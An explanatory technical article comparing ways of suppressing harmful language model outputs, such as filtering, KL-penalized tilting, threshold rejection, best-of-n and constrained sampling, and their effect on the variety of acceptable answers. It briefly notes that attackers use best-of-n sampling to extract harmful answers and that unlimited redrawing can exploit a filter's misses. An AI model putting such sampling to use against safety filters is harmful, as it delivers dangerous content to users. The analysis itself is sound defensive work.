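# Suppressing bad outputs or sharpening the whole distribution: how language models are kept from bad answers, and what happens to the variety of good ones

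## Removing a tail and sharpening a distribution: the two operations defined

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and randomly samples one according to those probabilities. It stops when it samples a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens sampled. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers for each prompt, and asking it the same question twice can produce different answers.

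Most of that probability usually falls on answers a reader would accept, but some falls on answers that nobody should get, such as working instructions for a weapon, or that nobody wants, such as gibberish. Developers can target only the bad answers by discarding a flagged answer and drawing another, lowering the probability of listed outputs in training, or putting a classifier (a separate program that scores text) around the model. Or they can collect judgments on which answers people prefer and train the model to give more of those, which also shifts the probability of harmless answers. Either approach can bring the probability of bad answers close to zero, but they affect the other answers differently. That difference matters to anyone who wants ten different plots for a story or several independent attempts at a proof.

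The reference model is the model before any intervention, and p(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a fixed prompt. Its harmful or low-quality tail, ε, is the total probability of the unacceptable answers. "Tail" refers to quality, so even the most likely answer can be in it. Benign variety is the range of acceptable answers a model gives to harmless requests, together with their relative frequencies.

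### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over all answers, and using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats. A model that always gives the same answer has entropy 0, and one that chooses evenly among n answers has entropy ln n. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

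The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution q has moved from the reference p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

KL(q‖p) is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under q than under p. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if q gives an answer that p never gives. Swapping q and p generally changes the value, which matters for training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that −KL(q‖p) equals the entropy of q plus the average of ln p(y) over answers drawn from q. Penalizing KL divergence therefore rewards a model for keeping its answers varied and for giving answers that were already likely under p.

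Neither number shows which answers became more or less likely. For example, swapping the probabilities of a common answer and a rare one leaves the entropy unchanged. The odds between two acceptable answers, compared before and after the operation, are a better measure of the change in benign variety.

### Filtering

The cleanest way to remove the tail is to set every unacceptable answer to zero and scale the rest up equally until the probabilities again sum to one:

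p*(y) = p(y) × [y acceptable] / (1 − ε)

The bracket is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. This is the filtered distribution. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derived it as the target for a model that must satisfy a yes/no condition on every output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free: the filter b(x) is 0 for text with a curse in it and 1 for all other text. (Their paper prints the two values the wrong way round.)

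Filtering does not change the odds between acceptable answers, because the factor 1/(1 − ε) cancels in the ratio p*(y)/p*(y′). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences that both pass the filter. If the reference model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times more likely than the same sentence with "Africa", so does the filtered distribution.

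Removing a tail of probability ε gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is −ln(1 − ε) nats. Every surviving answer becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/(1 − ε), so the average log-ratio is the logarithm of that factor. The divergence is 0.001 nats for a tail of one in a thousand, 0.051 for a tail of 5%, and 0.693 for a prompt on which half of all answers are unacceptable.

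No other distribution that avoids all unacceptable answers is as close to the reference model. To see why, take any such distribution c. On acceptable answers p(y) equals (1 − ε) p*(y), so ln(c/p) equals ln(c/p*) − ln(1 − ε). Averaging over answers drawn from c gives

KL(c‖p) = KL(c‖p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The last term is the divergence that the filter requires, and it is the same for every c that satisfies the filter. The middle term is the extra divergence that c adds, and it is zero only if c is the filtered distribution. Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity and state it for a wider class of constraints. The requirement that c stay close to the original model is necessary because without it, as they remark, one could satisfy the filter by always generating the same acceptable sentence.

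One can sample from p* by drawing from the reference model until an answer passes, then returning that answer. The chance of returning a passing answer y is p(y) × (1 + ε + ε² + …) = p(y)/(1 − ε). The average number of draws is 1/(1 − ε), which is close to 1 when the tail is small but grows very large as ε approaches 1.

### Tilting

Training on preferences starts from a graded signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score r(y) becomes the thing to maximize. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so that training maximizes

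Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

where β sets the price of drift. The best possible q has a closed form, which Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, among many others, write out:

q*(y) = p(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is one line of algebra showing that the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*), so raising it is the same as moving q closer to q*. *Logics-STEM* (2026), on training models for scientific reasoning, calls the operation exponential tilting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula, solved for r. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good.

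Tilting changes the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the gap in their rewards:

q*(y) / q*(y′) = p(y) / p(y′) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

Whenever two acceptable answers have different rewards, their odds move. Sharpening is the case where that movement concentrates probability on a few of them.

When β is zero, the reference model drops out of the objective, and the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward. This result is known as distribution collapse or mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out that collapse would follow even if r captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, because the objective penalizes any probability left on the second-best answer. They grant that in translation or summarization one may want only the single best output, but argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain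 the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

Khalifa and colleagues observed this collapse in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, across 17 experiments in which outputs had to have a given word, topic or tone. Models trained on the reward alone, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, met the condition very early in training but drifted very far and repeated themselves more, both within and across samples. When the condition was "very positive", outputs read like "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". A variant that rewarded sequences for their probability under the filtered target produced the same sentence, thanking the reader for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

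Papers disagree somewhat about how well the KL penalty protects against this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalized optimum gives every answer a probability above zero and concludes that the model cannot collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully, since the pressure toward collapse comes from the expected-reward objective itself. The second view is more useful in practice, because a probability above zero can be as low as one in a million, and a user who asks ten times will almost certainly not see an answer that rare.

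### Five answers worked through

Suppose a prompt has five possible answers, A to E, of which only E is harmful. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and −2, and β is 0.25.

| | Reward | Reference model | Filtered | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.703 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.048 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| E (harmful) | −2 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
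| Odds A:D | | 8:1 | 8:1 | 59:1 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.35 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.051 | 0.256 |
| Average reward | | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Both operations suppress E. Filtering removes it and divides the other four probabilities by 0.95, so the ratios among them don't change. Tilting multiplies A by e⁴ and D by e², so the odds between them grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, from 8:1 to 59:1. C and D have equal rewards and stay at 4:1 under both operations. Measured by entropy, the reference model is as spread out as 3.9 equally likely answers, the filtered distribution as 3.4, and the tilted one as 2.2. Removing E lowers entropy even when the ratios among the other answers stay the same, so a drop in entropy alone proves little about harm to benign variety.

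The Pythagorean identity splits tilting's KL divergence from the reference model, 0.256 nats, into two parts. Removing E accounts for 0.051 nats, and rearranging probability among A to D accounts for the other 0.205, about four fifths of the total. If the reference model never produced E, filtering would change nothing, but the same tilt would still move the distribution over the other four answers by 0.205 nats. On an ordinary harmless request, where the tail is tiny, nearly all the divergence from tilting comes from rearranging the acceptable answers.

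Tilting gives a higher average reward than filtering, so users get better answers if the reward tracks real quality. It becomes a problem when the reward gap between A and D reflects a taste for one style over another, or when D is the answer that one reader in twenty was looking for. A smaller β increases both the average reward and the loss of variety. At β = 0.05, A alone takes 98.6% of the probability, though every other answer keeps a share above zero.

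### A yes/no reward

The formulas do not make filtering inherently gentler than reinforcement learning. If A to D get a reward of 1, E gets 0, and β stays at 0.25, tilting raises the probabilities of the four acceptable answers by the same factor, so A:D stays at 8:1, while E falls to about 0.001. With β = 1, E falls only to 0.019.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove the general statement for models trained against a verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. The tilted distribution converges to the filtered one as β shrinks toward zero, and the gap between them is exactly the probability that the tilted distribution still puts on wrong answers. Filtering is therefore a limiting case of tilting, and an operation sharpens the distribution if and only if its signal ranks some acceptable answers above others.

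When β is exactly zero, the guarantee no longer holds. Every acceptable answer then earns the same reward, and the objective has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the filtered distribution and a model that always gives answer D are equally good solutions. Which one training produces depends on incidental details of the run. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers of reasoning models set β to zero.

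### Where targeting fails

In theory, then, a method can remove the tail and change nothing else. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The target can be badly specified, or the method can approximate a good target poorly. Deployed systems add a third, because they have to replace the answer that the filter removed.

Filtering targets bad answers only as well as the filter identifies them. If a filter flags the acceptable answer D along with E, both are removed, leaving A, B and C with probabilities of 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222, a divergence of 0.105 nats from the original distribution. Kim and colleagues do not address how to design accurate filters, and they warn that a method can obey its filter perfectly and still produce undesirable text.

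Graded labels can sharpen a distribution unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues show that if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, tilting with β = 1 multiplies each answer's probability by its probability of being inoffensive. Suppose a classifier is sure that A is inoffensive but scores the harmless D at 0.6, perhaps because D touches a delicate subject. The odds of A over D then rise from 8:1 to about 13:1. Human judgments are noisy too. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, though they were judging which text was better, which is often harder than judging whether a text is acceptable.

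A neural network has to be trained to imitate a filtered distribution, and Kim and colleagues explain why fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) cannot do this exactly. The function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities never outputs a true zero, so any answer possible before training remains possible after it. They also prove a more basic limit. Unless P = NP, there are models and filters for which no efficient token-by-token model has exactly the filtered distribution. The proof uses a model that writes out a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A token-by-token version of the filtered distribution would have to determine whether a solution exists while still writing the puzzle.

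The methods differ more in practice than in theory. In the GPT-2 experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, one comparison method combined a yes/no reward for "very positive" text with a KL penalty. In theory, this preserves the relative odds among positive sentences, as the previous section's arithmetic shows. In practice, two sentences made up 7,978 of the trained model's 10,000 samples. Their own method, which trains directly toward the filtered distribution, kept far more variety but did not fully satisfy the filter. In a related test, the target was a biography generator that wrote only about scientists, half of them women, but 75% of the outputs were about scientists and 29% about women.

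Preference training also has trouble preserving behavior that is already good. Hu and colleagues study a family of losses that includes DPO, and consider a reference model that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions about the training data, that any loss in the family that improves the model on the poor prompts also moves it away from the ideal on the good ones. This happens because the loss pushes the model in the same way on every prompt and can nearly always be lowered by moving away from the reference model.

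Redrawing from the reference model whenever the filter catches an answer gives exactly the filtered distribution, but other replacements do not. If the system answers with A whenever it catches E, A rises to 0.45 and the others don't change, so A:D becomes 9:1 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.053 nats. This distortion is small here but larger when the tail is large. If the system prints a fixed refusal instead, A to D keep their odds, but one user in twenty gets a refusal, including every user whose harmless answer the filter flagged by mistake. KL divergence is a poor guide in this case because it is infinite if the reference model never produces that message, even though the acceptable answers are unchanged.

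Blocking tokens during generation is the least obvious substitute. Suppose D and E share their opening words, and a filter forbids the one token that would turn the answer into E. All of E's probability then goes to D, which doubles to 0.10, and A:D falls from 8:1 to 4:1. The model produces no harmful text, but the odds among acceptable answers have changed. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". The filtered distribution would make a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something less likely from its first words, whereas a token block lets the sentence begin as usual and then forces a different ending.

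The same thing happens in tools that make a model's output obey a formal grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 17 valid strings. Each should keep a probability of 1/17, but token blocking makes some more likely than others. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that avoiding this requires weighting each candidate token by the probability that an answer continuing from it will end up valid. A next-token model does not give this probability directly, but redrawing whole answers avoids the need for it.

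## Rejection below a threshold compared with best-of-n selection

Redrawing whole answers takes only a model to sample from and a program that scores its output, so developers can add it to any model without training it further. They can reject answers that score below a threshold or keep the best of n answers, and these two methods affect harmless answers very differently.

In threshold rejection sampling, the developer sets a minimum score. The system draws an answer from the reference model, scores it, and returns it if the score reaches the minimum. Otherwise it discards the answer and draws again. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

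Papers use the term "rejection sampling" inconsistently. Xiong, Dong and colleagues note that many use it to mean best-of-n, including the report on Meta's Llama 2 models (*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The classical method, which John von Neumann described in 1951, produces samples from a target distribution q using draws from another distribution p. It keeps each draw with probability q(y)/(M p(y)), where M is the largest value of q(y)/p(y). If q is the filtered distribution, q(y)/p(y) is the same for every acceptable answer and zero for the rest, so the method keeps all acceptable answers and discards all others. Threshold rejection is therefore a special case of the classical method, but best-of-n is not, because whether it returns a given answer depends on what else it drew. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n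 Alignment Policy*, use "rejection sampling" for both procedures and call the threshold version "rewind-and-repeat".

### Divergence and number of draws

Let w be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single draw reaches the bar. The previous section's formulas for filtering carry over, with w in place of 1 − ε:

KL = ln(1/w), and the average number of draws = 1/w

The average number of draws is therefore e raised to the KL divergence. A filter that moves the distribution by 0.05 nats requires about 1.05 draws per answer, and one that moves it by 6 nats requires about 400. Developers rarely know w for a given prompt, but they can estimate the divergence by counting draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the system accepts draw number k, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) equals ln(1/w), the divergence, on average. The sum is 0 for an answer accepted on the first draw and 1.5 for one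 accepted on the third.

For best-of-n, let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Its KL divergence is easiest to find when there are so many possible answers that no draw ever repeats. Give each answer a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that u is uniform under the reference model. The highest of n draws then has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

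KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This expression gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, 0.636 for n = 4 and 3.62 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that treat it as exact, but prove that it is only an upper bound. When a model has few possible answers, many ranks belong to the same answer, and merging them cannot raise the divergence. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.693 nats), while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

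The expression is accurate when every possible answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, it overestimates by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A request for an essay easily meets that condition, but "What is the capital of France?" does not. For prompts like the latter, Beirami and colleagues found the expression loose once n reached about 20 on Gemma 9B, a Google model. Papers that used it therefore overstated how far best-of-n had drifted from the reference model.

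### Three answers worked through

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Suppose the worst answer is unacceptable and the other two are fine.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Middle:best odds | KL (nats) | Win rate | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 6:1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
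| Threshold rejection | 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 6:1 | 0.357 | 0.650 | 1.43 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.090 | 0.720 | 0.190 | 3.8:1 | 0.145 | 0.626 | 2 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 | 2.6:1 | 0.315 | 0.683 | 3 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 1.9:1 | 0.445 | 0.717 | 4 |
| Best-of-4, yes/no score | 0.008 | 0.850 | 0.142 | 6:1 | 0.316 | 0.646 | 4 |

The win rate is the chance that an answer from the new distribution outscores an independent answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half. Each answer's own win rate against the reference model is (F + F⁻)/2, which Beirami and colleagues call its calibrated reward. The three answers therefore have calibrated rewards of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, which the table uses. The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example, which cannot be right, because the reference model's win rate against itself would then be 63.5% instead of 50%.

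Threshold rejection removes the worst answer completely and leaves the odds between the other two at 6:1. Best-of-2 moves the distribution by 0.145 nats, less than threshold rejection does, but it still returns the worst answer 9% of the time, when both draws produce it. Getting that rate below 1% takes best-of-4, which moves the distribution further than threshold rejection does and lowers the odds between the two acceptable answers to about 1.9:1.

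Only the score changes in the last row. If the middle and best answers both score 1, the worst scores 0, and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-4 returns a random acceptable answer whenever it has drawn at least one. The worst answer keeps the same 0.8% probability as under ordinary best-of-4, but the odds of the middle answer against the best stay at 6:1, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.316 nats instead of 0.445. Best-of-n therefore sharpens a distribution only when its score ranks some acceptable answers above others, as was true of tilting in the previous section.

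### Why best-of-n wins on win rate

Best-of-3 beats threshold rejection in the table on both win rate and KL divergence, and this holds more generally. When there are very many possible answers, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is the upper limit when there are fewer answers and ties become possible. Threshold rejection has a win rate of 1 − w/2, because an accepted answer beats everything below the threshold and, on average, half of the share w above it.

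Suppose a developer wants answers that beat the reference model's 80% of the time. Best-of-4 achieves this with a KL divergence of 0.636 nats from the reference model. Threshold rejection needs an acceptance rate of 0.4, which gives a divergence of 0.916 nats. The smallest divergence any method could achieve is 0.617 nats, only slightly below best-of-4.

That optimum comes from exponential tilting with the rank u as the reward, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(tu) for some constant t. Best-of-n multiplies it by n uⁿ⁻¹, which is proportional to e^((n−1) ln u). Near the top of the ranking, ln u is close to u − 1, so the two rules are nearly the same. Threshold rejection instead multiplies the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor and removes every answer below it. It uses divergence to remove answers just below the threshold,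 which are hardly worse than those just above it, and uses none to favor the very best.

Threshold rejection achieves a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. It reaches 80% with an average of 2.5 draws, while best-of-4 needs four. With an average of four draws, threshold rejection reaches 87.5%. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend best-of-n for keeping drift low and threshold rejection for raising the score when compute is limited.

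Neither measure captures variety among acceptable answers. Take two acceptable answers, one at the 95th percentile of the score and one at the 55th. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds between them by (0.95/0.55)³, or about 5.2, whereas threshold rejection leaves the odds unchanged if both pass. On a harmless request where every answer passes, threshold rejection always returns the first draw, so the distribution stays the same. Best-of-4 still moves it by up to 0.636 nats, all of it among acceptable answers. This helps someone who wants the one proof most likely to be correct, but not someone who wants ten different story plots, because repeated requests tend to return high scorers of the same kind.

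Maximizing the win rate does not guarantee that the worst answers disappear. In the three-answer example, the distribution with the highest win rate at 0.357 nats, the same as threshold rejection, gives the answers probabilities of 0.054, 0.584 and 0.362. It wins 70% of the time, against 65% for threshold rejection, but still returns the unacceptable answer about once in 18 requests.

### When the score is wrong

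The calculations so far assume that the score ranks answers correctly. In practice the score usually comes from a reward model, which makes mistakes, and these mistakes affect best-of-n more as n grows. An answer that the reward model wrongly rates as excellent may be very rare, but best-of-n returns it when it appears among the n draws.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The paper also analyzes how close best-of-n can come to the highest achievable true reward, given the reward model's average squared error. With a well-chosen N, best-of-n is optimal only if no answer is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the ideal model than under the reference model. If only the average of this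 ratio is bounded, best-of-n falls short of the optimum, and past a critical N it gets worse. The paper's alternative uses a form of rejection sampling that penalizes answers whose probability would have to rise a great deal. Its performance stops depending on N once N is large enough.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favorable verdict by changing the question. They argue that for dialogue or creative writing nobody observes a true numerical reward, only which of two answers people prefer. So they measure success by win rate, and they measure the reward model's error η by how often it misjudges pairs of ordinary answers. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal model π is, up to a constant,

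N η ln(1/η) + E_K(π‖p), with K = N / ln(1/η)

The first term grows with N and comes from selection exploiting errors in the scores. The second is the part of π's probability that exceeds K times the reference model's, and it shrinks as N grows because more draws make rare good answers easier to find. Sriraman and Block prove that, in general, no procedure using the same samples and scores can do better by more than the logarithmic factor. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

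Best-of-N selection still does damage when N is too large, and one remedy is a form of threshold rejection. It maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for making any answer more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model. The solution keeps only the top 1/M of the reference model's answers by score and leaves their relative odds unchanged. To approximate it, a system draws N answers and returns one at random from the best N/M. With M = 4 and N = 100, it picks at random from the top 25. For a fixed M, a larger N only makes the approximation more accurate.

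This is consistent with the finding that best-of-n beats threshold rejection on win rate per nat, because the two results use different measures of drift. KL divergence averages the changes over all answers, so a smooth preference for higher ranks achieves a given win rate with the least divergence. If the limit is instead on how much likelier any single answer may become, it is best to raise the whole top group to that limit. However, Sriraman and Block set the threshold at a percentile of the score, so with M = 4 their method discards three quarters of the reference model's answers even when all of them are acceptable. Keeping them all would require a fixed standard of acceptability.

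Threshold rejection with a fixed standard can also select for the filter's errors. Suppose a prompt leads the reference model to write harmful text 99.9% of the time, and the filter passes every harmless answer but misses one harmful answer in a hundred. Each draw then has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmless answer that passes and a just under 1% chance of producing a harmful one that passes. A system that redraws until something passes will return a harmful answer about 91% of the time, while one that refuses after the first flagged draw will return one about 1% of the time. A limit on redraws is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to save computing, and it doesn't change the relative odds of the answers the system returns. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n in a similar way, drawing many answers and keeping the one that scores highest on a harmful goal.

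### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, the whole number n, and it depends only on the order of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature λ. The system draws n answers as before, then picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(r(yᵢ)/λ), where r(yᵢ) is the answer's score. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows large, the choice becomes uniform and the output follows the reference model.

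For any fixed λ, the output converges to the exponentially tilted distribution with β = λ as n increases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the output is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At λ = 0.25, a thousand draws keep this bound to about 0.013 nats, but at λ = 0.1 the same bound requires over 400,000. Stronger tilting needs more draws because it depends on the highest-scoring answers, and the method cannot favor an answer it never draws.

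The paper illustrates the advantage over plain best-of-n with three answers that have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 picks the middle answer 54% of the time because it outranks the most common answer, even though its reward is nearly as low. The average reward is 0.28 at a KL divergence of 0.60 nats from the original distribution, while exponential tilting reaches 0.37 at the same divergence. Plain best-of-n comes close to the tilted optimum only at around n = 50.

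Soft best-of-n lets developers choose how much to sharpen, but whenever acceptable answers score differently it still changes the odds between them.

### Low acceptance rates and token blocking

Only threshold rejection with a fixed standard exactly preserves the relative odds of the acceptable answers. The average number of draws it needs per answer depends entirely on the acceptance rate. If it rejects 1% of outputs, it needs about 1.01 draws. It becomes impractical when acceptable outputs are rare, as when a model must write in a strict format or include a particular word. Xiong and colleagues note that the problem worsens for long or complex outputs, where the ratio between the target's probabilities and the model's can grow exponentially.

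The usual shortcut is to block each token that would break the rule. This changes the odds between acceptable answers, as the previous section showed, and it can also lead a model into dead ends. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model under that rule can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking it, but then has no sensible way to continue. Whole-answer rejection would discard that attempt and start again.

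Checking every token against a rule is also slow, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token, check only that one, remove it if it breaks the rule, and draw again from the rest. This produces the same output distribution as blocking, usually with far fewer checks. It therefore has the same distortion, because neither method looks ahead. To correct for this, the method estimates at each step how much of the model's next-token probability falls on tokens the rule allows, since a low value is a sign of a dead end. The method develops several partial answers in parallel and uses these estimates to drop the unpromising ones and duplicate the others, which approximates the filtered distribution.

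### Learning from rejected answers

Threshold rejection normally keeps no record of the answers it discards, so it may draw the same bad answer repeatedly. Adaptive rejection sampling records rejected answers and excludes them from later draws. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rules that a program can check on an unfinished answer, such as the grammar of a programming language.

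The CARS method first draws an answer from the model without blocking anything. Then, at every position in that answer, it finds each next token that would have made a valid answer impossible, including tokens the model didn't choose. It stores these beginnings that can't lead to a valid answer in a tree and subtracts their probability from all later draws.

In the paper's example, a valid string is a series of 0s and 1s joined by plus signs, and the model writes "0++". Adaptive rejection sampling rules out strings that start with "0++", which removes about 0.09 of the total probability. CARS also rules out strings that start with a plus sign or two digits in a row, and removes about 0.64.

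After each update, the method multiplies the probability of each next token by the share of its continuations not forbidden in the tree, then rescales. This adjusts the probabilities of earlier tokens to account for forbidden endings, which token blocking cannot do. Until the tree is complete, the system can still draw invalid answers, but it rejects them. The accepted answers therefore follow the filtered distribution exactly from the first sample, and the acceptance rate can only rise.

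Parys and colleagues tested CARS on tasks that need many different valid outputs. One was generating XML files to test a program for bugs, where more varied files run more of its code. CARS needed about 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while plain and adaptive rejection both failed to produce that many in 2,000. The CARS files reached about 7,985 lines of the program's code, against 7,115 for files made by token blocking. An approximate method based on repeated resampling nearly matched CARS, at about 7,965.

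When Llama 3.1 8B designed molecules, CARS needed 183 attempts to produce 100 valid ones, compared with 220 for adaptive rejection and 793 for plain rejection. Its molecules scored 0.85 on a chemical measure of diversity, against 0.82 for token blocking, a difference well within the spread between trials. The gap in chemical validity was larger, at 87% for CARS and 70% for token blocking. When the same model wrote database queries, 57.8% of the queries from CARS gave the right result, compared with 52.5% under token blocking. Plain rejection scored 57.6%, as expected since it samples the same distribution as CARS, but it used nearly twice as many attempts.

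CARS fails when violations of the rule can't be detected early. If an answer must have a certain token in twentieth place, checking the first 19 tokens can't detect a violation, and each rejection rules out only a tiny amount of probability. On one database-testing task, no exact method produced 100 valid files within the limit for the Qwen models in the study. Harmful content is probably harder to detect early than grammar errors, because few openings rule out every acceptable ending. CARS stays exact when prefix checks are unavailable, but it then gains little over adaptive rejection. The tree also helps most when users request many outputs for the same prompt.

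### GUARD: training a proposal model, then rejecting

Kim and colleagues handle low acceptance rates by training a second model to produce acceptable answers more often, then applying rejection to its outputs. They call the combination GUARD.

Kim and colleagues chose this design because they concluded that training alone cannot guarantee a constraint and that the finished answer must be checked. Fine-tuning leaves every forbidden answer some chance of appearing, and unless P = NP, no efficient token-by-token model can match every filtered distribution. That theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out good approximations.

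Rejection supplies the guarantee, and training determines the speed and the remaining distortion. Let g be the filtered distribution, a′ the trained model, g′ the output after rejection, and w′ the trained model's acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + ln(1/w′)

The left side measures how poorly the trained model imitates the filtered distribution. It equals the distortion that remains after rejection plus a term that grows with the share of draws rejected. Neither part can be negative, so training a′ closer to g puts a tighter limit on both.

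They made a′ in three ways. The first added an instruction to the prompt. The second fine-tuned on the original model's answers that passed the filter. The third used the distributional method that Khalifa and colleagues had applied to GPT-2, which samples from the model during training and weights each sample by how likely it is under the filtered distribution. This third method worked best when it started from a model already fine-tuned on passing answers generated with an instruction, because that model produced plenty of acceptable text from the beginning.

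The first test required Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text. It did so unprompted in 0.23% of samples, or one in 435. After training with a budget of 800,000 samples, GUARD's acceptance rate was 41.6%, which means about 2.4 draws per accepted text. The second test required a GPT-2 story with a sad opening to end with a very happy sentence, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

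In the "amazing" test, the filtered distribution diverged from GUARD's output by 0.633 nats. On a geometric average, a text from the filtered distribution was a little over half as likely under GUARD as under the filtered distribution itself. GUARD is therefore an approximation, unlike plain rejection or CARS. Kim and colleagues compared it with a sampler that writes normally and, if "amazing" has not appeared by the last token, forces it there. That sampler always satisfies the rule, but its divergence was 6.06 nats. The original model's divergence from the filtered distribution is ln 435, or about 6.07 nats, so forcing the word brought the model essentially no closer to how it naturally writes texts containing "amazing".

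Adding an instruction to the prompt raised the acceptance rate without any training but reduced variety, even among the texts that passed rejection. Instructed texts tended to use "amazing" early and to stay generic, whereas under the filtered distribution the word appeared fairly evenly throughout the text. Kim and colleagues measured overlap between samples as the average share of short word sequences they had in common. For five-word sequences, the overlap was 0.032 under the filtered distribution, 0.040 under GUARD with the distributional method and 0.156 with the instruction. In the story test, the figures were 0.337, 0.344 and 0.554.

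Kim and colleagues recommend skipping the training when the original model already passes the filter often enough. If a model gives an unacceptable answer to one request in a hundred, plain rejection samples exactly from the filtered distribution and takes almost no extra compute.

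## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of chosen outputs

Rejection leaves the model unchanged, so the filter has to catch the same kinds of bad answer on every request. Developers can instead train the model to make those answers less likely. Unlikelihood training does this by adding a loss term to ordinary training that penalizes the probability the model gives to a list of unwanted outputs.

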